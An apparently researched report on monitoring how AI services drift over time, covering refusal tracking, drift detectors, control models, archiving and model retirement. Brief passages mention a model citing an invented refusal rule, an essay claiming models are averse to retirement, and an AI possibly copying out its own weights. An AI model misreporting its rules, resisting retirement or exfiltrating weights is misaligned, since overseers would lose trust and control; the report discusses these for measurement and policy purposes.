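Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe an ongoing monitoring system called AI Watchman. They chose 421 topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them. They recorded each page's revision number so that later edits would not change the test. AI Watchman prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and counts how often they refuse. It also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation filter. In 2025 it tested the filter weekly and the chatbots every two weeks, because one round of chatbot tests took about ten days.

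Refusals were rare overall, from 1.2% of pages for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but they rose abruptly on some topics. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise. In the week of 2 September, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate on pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. GPT-4.1's rate on the same topic reached 30% soon afterwards.

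These percentages come from at most ten pages per topic, so the Israel figure rose by about four pages and the GPT-5 abortion figure by two. Over the summer, GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages on some dates and repeated them on others. Dai and colleagues asked for each page only once per round, so they can't tell how many of those reversals were due to chance. The project follows 52 categories on five systems, and the most striking jump among the resulting 260 curves is probably partly due to chance.

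The researchers checked the abortion result by asking GPT-4.1 for four pages 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times, "History of abortion" every time, and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused the last of these in the regular rounds. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page used as a control. The reruns confirm that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages in September. They are weaker evidence that refusals had risen since July, because nobody had run the same test then, and they did not include GPT-5.

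AI Watchman also changed its procedure during the series. In the first round, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals were complaints that a page was too long. From 15 August, the software cut such pages to 19,000 characters and asked again, which removed some refusals. Both Israel readings came after this change, so it doesn't explain that rise, but it makes GPT-4.1's July and September totals hard to compare. The software recognises refusals from a list of phrases, and GPT-5 needed an almost entirely new list. If a provider rewords its refusals, the measured rate can fall even if the model refuses as often as before. An overlap run that applied both procedures to the same answers would have measured the effect of each change.

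### Election questions every day for sixteen weeks

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues questioned 12 models from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, such as one beginning "I am a Democrat", for a total of 12,606 prompts. They repeated most of the prompts nearly every day.

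They sorted the questions by what ought to change the answers. News could reasonably change a model's predictions of the result but should not change its descriptions of the electoral process, so a shift in those descriptions would point to a change in the model. Another 32 questions, on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, had nothing to do with the election and would show whether an update had affected the whole model or only its political answers. Eight of the models had no internet access, so news could reach them only through an update.

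To compare free-text answers, Cen and colleagues converted each one into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then measured its distance from the model's average answer to the same question. The graphs show three steps, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. OpenAI caused the last step by switching the name `gpt-4o` from the model's May snapshot to its August snapshot, and only GPT-4o's answers shifted at that step.

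The 3 September step is stranger, because it appeared at once in several Claude and GPT models, including some Claude models that the team had requested by dated snapshot. The changes were slight but persistent. For example, a refusal to predict votes now began with an apology. Cen and colleagues could not find the cause. They report switching to a different Perplexity model that day, so at least one part of their own set-up changed. A wider change in their software would explain why responses from two rival companies' models changed together, though not why those from Google's Gemini stayed the same. Running an unchanged model through the same software would probably have shown whether the software was responsible.

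### Hourly readings of 189 services

The detector that compares token probabilities after the single letter "x" is cheap enough to run all the time. Chauvin and colleagues ran it hourly for more than four months in 2025 on 189 endpoints, each a single model from a single provider. They collected 1.7 million responses and identified 37 suspected changes.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Combined years of tracking | Endpoints |
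|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

The rates for single providers are rough. Even if OpenAI's endpoints each changed 0.4 times a year, 6.9 years of tracking would show no change about 6% of the time. DeepSeek's rate of zero is almost no evidence that its endpoints are stable.

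Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the tracked endpoints served such models, but it still shows that public parameters don't guarantee a constant service. The host may have stored the parameters with fewer bits or changed its software. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a harmless change in how the software splits text. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

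The researchers had no confirmed changes to check against, so they set a high threshold. The software compared the latest 24 hourly readings with the 24 before them. It reported a change only if S, the average difference in log probability, exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

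### Fixed and moving baselines

A rule that compares each day with the day before catches abrupt changes well but slow drift poorly. Suppose a service's log probabilities all move by 0.02 a day in the same direction. Adjacent days then always differ by 0.02, and S never comes near 1.0. Compared with the first day, however, S reaches 2.0 after a hundred days, when the probabilities have changed by a factor of about seven. A real service would more likely move in small steps, such as 0.2 every ten days, but the result would be the same. The other condition makes this worse, because frequent small changes raise the recent average and the software comes to treat them as normal.

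Comparing each month's benchmark score only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. Suppose a tester runs a frozen evaluation set every month, the chance error in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the service gets worse by half a point a month. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the minimum detectable drift is about 4 points. A comparison with the previous month would be statistically significant about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% expected from chance alone. The expected drop from the first month's score would reach 4 points after eight months.

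Control charts, which factories use to monitor production, can do better. Chauvin and colleagues mention one kind, the CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Each month the tester takes the shortfall from the baseline, subtracts an allowance for noise, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. In the example, the shortfalls average 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points over the first five months. After subtracting an allowance of half a point, the tester adds 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, so the total reaches 5, a common alarm limit, in about the fifth month. If the service hadn't changed and the baseline was accurate, a false alarm would come only about once in 900 tests.

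It is still common to compare each version of a model only with the one before it. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI systems, recommends measuring the share of requests on which consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or refusing. This shows how much each update changes, but not how far the model has moved from the first version. After ten updates that each change 2% of the outcomes, the latest version could differ from the first on anywhere from none to 20% of requests.

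The average of the whole series, which Cen and colleagues used, is a riskier baseline. If a model gives one answer for the first half of a study and another for the second, the average lies midway between them. Every answer is equally far from that average, so a graph of the distances shows no step. If the answers drifted steadily, the distance would shrink until the middle of the study and then grow, which looks like a change that reversed itself.

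Chauvin and colleagues' later detector uses prompts with two almost equally likely replies and compares every reading with a fixed reference taken at the start. They have tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. With a fixed reference, an unusual first day distorts every later comparison, but spreading the baseline readings over a week or two reduces that risk. After a large shift, every reading also differs from the old baseline, so comparing with recent readings is better for dating the next change. A tester can make both comparisons with the same stored answers.

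### Subtracting a control model

The tester needs a control model to tell whether the service or the test changed, because neither kind of baseline can show this. Chemists similarly measure a reference material of known composition between samples. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends this for automated laboratories. It also advises deciding beforehand how large a shift should stop the work, and setting aside every measurement made since the last good check.

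For an AI service, the tester can store an open-weight model and run it on the same dates, with the same questions, querying software and judge. Suppose the scores, in percent, are these:

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 82.0 | 78.0 | −4.0 |
| Control model | 70.0 | 67.5 | −2.5 |
| Service minus control | 12.0 | 10.5 | −1.5 |

The control's parameters are the same in June as in January, so its 2.5-point fall must come from the measurement or from noise. Perhaps the company that hosts the judge model updated it. Subtracting the control's change gives an estimated fall of 1.5 points for the service itself.

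The subtraction also adds noise. If each score has a chance error of 0.8 points, the error is 1.1 points for the service's change and 1.6 for the corrected change. The 4-point fall looked highly significant, but the corrected fall of 1.5 points can't be distinguished from zero. The minimum detectable drift rises from 3.2 points to 4.5. Asking the control each question ten times lowers it to 3.3, if the error comes only from variation in the answers. The control runs on the tester's own computer, so the extra answers cost little.

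The method assumes that a change in the measurement moves the service's and the control's scores by the same number of points, which is only roughly true. If a new judge wrongly fails one good answer in twenty, a service at 82% loses 4.1 points and a control at 70% loses 3.5, so subtracting the control's change leaves a false decline of 0.6 points. Two controls, one scoring above the service and one below it, would show how the effect varies with the score.

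A control can't show which part of the service changed. New parameters, a new system prompt, a stricter filter, cheaper hardware and a fault in the provider's network would all change the service's results but not the control's. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates "version drift", in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from "product drift", in which it replaces or removes the model. Both kinds of drift can produce identical scores.

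Infrastructure faults alone can make a model's answers worse. According to Chauvin and colleagues, this happened to Claude in 2025, when faults in Anthropic's systems went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if the affected answers had scored 30 points lower, the average score would have fallen by less than 5 points.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a change under a Claude identifier that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. The study split the model's bias toward "yes" or "no" into components. On later dates one component had halved while another was unchanged, so a single total could have hidden the change. The service had also changed how often the model reasoned before answering. The model did so in 59% of runs in June, but in every run when the researchers later tried to restore the original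 conditions. Kaplan's experiments showed that reasoning can strongly affect measured drift. A tester should therefore record the amount of reasoning beside each answer, if the provider reveals it, because no control model can supply that information.

An open-weight model run by a hosting company is a much less useful control than a stored copy, because the company can change it too, as 34 of the 37 changes in the hourly tracking suggest. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o as a similar control, but they accessed it through an alias. Its steady results were reassuring, but if they had changed as well, the researchers could not have told whether their method or OpenAI was responsible.

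### The case for permanent monitoring, and its cost

Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers should question the main AI services continuously instead of relying on occasional audits. Danaé Metaxa is one of AI Watchman's creators, and Alex Engler directs a research centre on media and technology at the University of Pennsylvania. Their main concern is politics, and they cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally.

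The strongest part of the argument for repeated questioning is that the evidence disappears. Researchers in 2028 will know what chatbots told voters in 2026 only if somebody asked at the time and kept the answers. Services also change without announcement, sit inside larger products with their own filters, and increasingly adapt to what they remember about each user. Continuous API monitoring deals better with unannounced changes than with filters or personalisation. It would record how the API changed from week to week, but it would miss the personalised answers that a particular voter saw.

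Some of Metaxa and Engler's examples are less secure than their general case. They report that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their earlier level within a week. That could reflect a short-lived policy, or just two pages that GPT-5 refuses some of the time. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that such data can't prove what caused a change, and they recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result.

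Twenty repeats per page are enough to measure change across a topic, but not on a single page. If a model refuses a page about half the time, 20 answers on each of two dates would reliably detect only a change of about 44 percentage points or more. With ten such pages, the smallest detectable change for the group falls to about 14 points. The 40-point rise for Israel would have been easy to confirm, but detecting a slow drift of 2 or 3 points would still require far more pages.

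Repeats also make monitoring expensive. Dai and colleagues estimated that running AI Watchman weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in fees with one answer per page, and roughly $170,000 to $360,000 with 15 to 25 answers. Cen and colleagues spent about $33,500, plus $11,300 of free credit from OpenAI and Google, on sixteen weeks of election questions. Chauvin and colleagues mention that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

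Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and foundations and universities to share the infrastructure. They also want a new programme at the National Science Foundation, the American government's research funder. They call for legal protection for researchers because they expect some companies to sue, as social media companies have done. Funding from the companies being tested would make the work affordable but could discourage unwelcome findings. Cen and colleagues state that the donors of their credits had no influence on the study.

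How often to test depends on the kind of change the monitor is meant to find. At AI Watchman's prices, asking every question 20 times would cost about $220,000 to $290,000 a year if done weekly, and about $50,000 to $65,000 if done monthly. Monthly testing would suit slow drift, where precise readings over many years matter most, but it could easily miss a policy that lasted a week. The cheap hourly detectors can partly fill that gap, but the monthly runs should go ahead even without an alarm, because a detector that compares each day with the last can miss a slow drift entirely.

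## Retired and unidentified models, and what can be archived

Once a developer shuts down a closed model, nobody outside the company can ask it a new question, and the test series has only the records that testers saved. A series can also break while a service is still running if nobody can establish which model gave the answers.

Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code, was an early case of the first problem. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users that it would shut Codex down three days later. Many published studies depended on the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that other researchers would be unable to check or extend that work. OpenAI then let researchers apply for continued access, so repeating a published Codex experiment required the company's permission.

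Such losses are now routine. *Auditing a Moving Target* describes tests of four models in September 2025. A year later, two had been shut down and a third was no longer available on the service the researchers used. The researchers could repeat the tests only on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027.

### Five releases, two of them retired

Suppose a tester has tested five releases from one developer on a fixed set of 200 questions, and the developer has since retired the first two releases. The tester then finds that the scoring software rejected correct answers that included a unit, such as "5 km" instead of "5", and that later releases added units more often. The tester also writes 50 new questions. The scores, in percent, are invented.

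| Release | Status | Recorded score | Corrected score | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retired | 70 | 71 | Unobtainable |
| 2 | Retired | 71 | 72 | Unobtainable |
| 3 | Available | 72 | 74 | 58 |
| 4 | Available | 70 | 75 | 61 |
| 5 | Available | 69 | 77 | 60 |

The last two releases appear to get worse in the recorded scores, but the corrected scores rise throughout. A tester who kept every answer can rescore all five releases and compare all ten pairs. If the tester kept only the totals, the first two scores can't be corrected, so only the other three releases can be compared, in three pairs. Comparing the second release's uncorrected 71 with the third's corrected 74 would show a rise of 3 points, when the correct figure is 2.

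A tester who kept the mark for each question, even without the answer, can make a partial repair by dropping every question that involves units and comparing all five releases on the rest. The same method works when a question was badly worded, which rescoring can't fix. If 10 of the 200 questions were badly worded, the tester can compare five releases on 190 questions or three releases on 200 repaired questions. The first option is much better for detecting slow drift, because losing a twentieth of the questions adds little noise, but three releases are too few to show a trend.

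The new questions can only cover releases 3, 4 and 5. Linking the two tests, as described earlier, might give a rough estimate of the total release 2 would have scored on the new questions. It can't show how release 2 would have answered any particular question, and it doesn't help if the new questions test a behaviour that the old ones didn't.

Testing through an alias can remove another release from the series. If the tester tried to reach release 4 through an alias and didn't save the name of the model that replied, the score of 75 could belong to release 3, release 4 or a mixture of them, because the developer may have switched the alias before or during the test.

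### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

The three companies' policies differ most in what happens after a model's last day. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names meant to stay fixed | Dated snapshots | All full model names, with or without a date | Stable names, which "usually" don't change |
| Names that move | Aliases such as `chat-latest` | Short names for some models older than version 4.6 | Aliases such as `gemini-flash-latest` |
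| Minimum notice for standard models | 6 months | 60 days | None stated |
| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Sometimes go to a newer model |
| Outside access after retirement | Possibly, by buying dedicated capacity | Claude Opus 3 only, on request | No scheme listed |
| Promise to keep the weights | None on its retirement page | For at least the company's lifetime | None listed |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. It gave six months' notice for the GPT-5 and o3 snapshots that close on 11 December 2026, but three months, from 14 October to 14 January, for GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots. According to *Auditing a Moving Target*, OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period, and Mistral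 also gave three months instead of a promised six. The companies make these promises in documentation that they can edit at any time. The study examined six firms' contracts and found none that guarantees a stable model.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company has kept its shorter promise, giving at least 60 days' notice for each retirement it lists between November 2024 and April 2026. Claude Haiku 3 had exactly 60. In November 2025, *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) added a promise that Anthropic would keep the weights of every publicly released model and of models used heavily inside the company. Anthropic could therefore reopen a retired model, but outsiders have no right to use it.

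Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 shows that an informal assurance may not keep a model available for a long series. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted the 2.5 models to existing users but said they were "not deprecated" and would run "until further notice". On 2 November, it announced that from 1 December requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for `gemini-2.5-flash` to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, as reported in Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026). Some old requests will fail because the new models don't accept their settings, but others will return normal-looking answers from a different model.

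Firerun considers a silent redirection worse than a shutdown, and for a test series it clearly is. A shutdown leaves an obvious gap, but if the name Gemini 2.5 is redirected to another model before the December test, the series still gets a December score, and the difference from November looks like a sudden change in Gemini 2.5.

Cloud companies that resell models set their own retirement dates, which can extend the time available for testing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A tester who moved to Bedrock would have reached the model through a different system, and so would have needed an overlap run on both services before April. The differences between services can be substantial. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds a content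 filter to OpenAI's models by default.

### Connecting a tested model to the one in use

Developers publish safety test results for new models. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether outsiders can confirm that those results describe the model now answering the public's questions. It reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers (7 developers and 6 hosting companies). Its standard was a full "chain of custody", a term for the records that show a piece of evidence in court is the same object the police collected.

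To connect a test result to the AI model people are using, a provider has to name the exact version it tested, show users which version is answering them, and explain which later changes would lead to new tests or limit the old results. None of the 13 providers publicly documented all three. A company may keep perfect records internally, but an outside tester can't use them.

The paper also reports four small experiments, or probes, on running services:

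- One examined replies that steer the user toward something safer without refusing. A scorer that counts only refusals would miss them.
- Another compared different endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model.
- A third compared languages within a single deployment.
- The last repeated questions under deterministic settings for 30 days.

Behaviour could vary with the type of response, the place where the model ran, the language and the date. The researchers could not identify the cause of these variations because no public information linked any of the services to a specific tested version. If a reply changed on day 17 of the 30, for example, the deterministic settings would make chance a less likely explanation, but any part of the served system could have caused the change. Comparing two languages on the same day rules out a change over time, but it can't show whether the model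 treats them differently or a filter works better in one of them.

Even a well-documented model can be hard to match to its published test results. OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while software developers request dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the report does not state which snapshot produced the results. Of the nine AI developers they examined, seven published safety figures, but only Anthropic named a fixed model that outsiders could request. Some of Anthropic's figures for dangerous abilities were still the highest from several internal versions.

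Even a model's exact name may not be enough to identify what was tested. In the tests of GPT-4.1, the researchers asked the model how much to invest in an invented startup, varying only the founder's name, gender and university. In September 2025 it gave graduates of elite universities €16,950 more on average. A year later, with the same snapshot name and identical prompts, the gap was €12,966. Taken together, the nine measured effects changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. For Claude Fable 5.1, the same gap grew by about €34,000 in five weeks. The researchers can't tell whether the providers changed the models or the systems around them.

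A model's own explanation doesn't settle the matter either. *The name is not the model* compared two serving routes. On one, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not exist in the logged system prompt. The model could have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service could have added it, and users can't tell which.

Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, so a tester who saves the hash can later confirm that the same files are running. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other fifteen companies they examined, and they conclude that the obstacle doesn't seem to be fundamentally technical.

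### Three kinds of archive

Researchers have used Rothamsted's stored soil to answer questions that Lawes and Gilbert could not have asked. Archives of AI tests vary in how much they let researchers answer new questions.

| Later question | Scores only | Full answers with settings | Runnable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the total score change? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which questions changed? | Only with a mark for each question | Yes | Yes, by rerunning them |
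| What would a corrected scorer or a new judge model find? | No | Yes | Yes, with fresh answers |
| How much do the model's answers vary? | Only with separate marks for repeats | Only if the tester repeated questions | Yes |
| How would the model answer a new question? | No | No | Yes |
| What did the public service reply on a given date? | No | Yes, to the questions asked | No |

The last row shows why answers are worth saving even when the weights are preserved. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July with the same weights and a new safety filter. Rerunning those weights years later would give the same results for June and July, although users may have received different answers. Only answers collected before and after the change would show what the filter did.

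Weights are the only archive that allows new experiments. A researcher who has them can ask the model new questions, fine-tune it, examine its internal activity, or run it beside the latest release. The researcher also needs the software that splits text into tokens, the model's conversation format, and a program and computer that can still run the model.

Storage space is a minor obstacle. Ten 400-word answers to each of 500 questions come to 2 million words, or about 12 megabytes. An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a memory stick, and a model with a trillion parameters would need about 2 terabytes. Outside testers need the developer's permission to archive a closed model, so full answers are the best archive that most of them can make.

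### What to store with each run

The most useful details to archive often seem too obvious to write down. In the startup study, the researchers did not record which model name the services returned in 2025. They later found billing records that supported the identities of three of the four models. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to check the fourth, GPT-4.1, so the only evidence of its identity in 2025 is the program that requested it. The researchers had saved the prompts, so they could show that the 2025 and 2026 files were identical byte for byte.

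A tester should keep:

- **The complete request.** This includes the system prompt, the formatting, the order of the questions and a hash of the file.
- **The requested and returned model names, for every call.** The returned name can be less precise than the requested one. *DatalogBench* (2026) sent 3,264 requests for `deepseek-v4-flash`, and the service reported `deepseek-flash` every time.
- **The time and route.** The record should give the provider, the region if known, and whether the answer came from an app or a developer interface.
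- **All settings, including defaults.** Providers don't all accept the same ones. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), one provider rejected temperature 0 and accepted only 0.6.
- **Every raw reply.** Refusals, errors, retries and unfinished answers belong here, along with the amount of reasoning if the provider reveals it. In the startup study, 251 replies broke the required format. The researchers recovered them all from the raw text, and discarding them would have biased one model's result.
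- **The scoring method.** That means the code, the judge model's exact version and instructions, and its reply to each answer.
- **The control model's answers from the same session.** Its weights, software and hardware details should go in the same archive.
- **Dated copies of the provider's pages.** Changelogs, retirement notices and safety reports can change or disappear. Abraham and Bucknall had to reconstruct some earlier versions from the Internet Archive.

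These records let a later reader see whether a jump in the scores coincided with a change in the returned model name, the route or a setting, but they don't prove that the provider reported the name truthfully.

### Why developers retire models, and who could still use them

Anthropic retires models mainly because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Google also cited capacity when it restricted Gemini 2.5. Even a rarely used model needs expensive chips kept available and engineers to keep it working as the surrounding software changes. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* was sceptical of this explanation because OpenAI offers something like a hundred models, but a company can afford a long list even if each extra model is expensive.

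Safety is a further reason, since both OpenAI and Anthropic present newer models as safer replacements. Security is a separate argument against keeping the weights at all. *On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should break its promise to keep a model's weights if the model turns out to be dangerously good at, say, designing biological weapons, because somebody could steal the stored weights or an AI system could copy them out. The argument is persuasive for an exceptional model like this but much weaker for an ordinary retired one, because the same company usually holds the weights of newer and more capable models.

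Anthropic acknowledges that retirement harms research because scientists "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". The loss is greatest for studies of slow drift, where every comparison needs an old release. Fiora Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many models, especially older Claude models, are averse to being retired and that disregarding this could harm alignment. Anthropic also lists risks to model welfare among its reasons for preserving weights, but calls them the most speculative.

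Restricted access could meet much of the research need without keeping every model open to millions of users. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its app, and to developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to approve requests liberally. This helps testers, because they can still compare Opus 3's answers to new questions with those of current models. But Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users were fond of it, and makes no such promise for other models. Testers would need access to a series of consecutive releases to measure a trend.

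OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity is less certain, because it applies "in some cases" and developers have to ask the sales team. That is a poor basis for a public record that has to last for decades, though it may suit a business whose product depends on an old model.

Restarting old models at fixed times would be cheaper. In the same online discussion, one commenter expected this to cost nearly as much as running them permanently. Another replied that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly restart would need negligible computing power unless the software was hard to set up. The second view seems more accurate for frozen questions, because two days a month is about 7% of the time, and a tester looking for slow drift could run the model for only two days a year. The developer would still have to maintain the software, and no company has published figures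 that would establish the cost.

For models too dangerous to open even to approved researchers, the developer could run the questions itself and return the answers. Outsiders would then have to trust that the developer had used the right model and returned all the answers, which is the same gap in the chain of custody. An independent observer could reduce that problem.

Any such scheme also needs permission to test the models. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it, mostly through clauses about competing products. Like Metaxa and Engler, they propose legal protection for good-faith testing.

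Until companies offer dependable access to retired models, the notice period before retirement is the tester's last chance to collect evidence. A sensible final run would put the frozen questions, with repeats, to both the old release and its successor. It should also include perhaps several thousand other questions about behaviours that nobody is tracking yet. If one of those behaviours later becomes important, the retired model's answers will already be in the archive.
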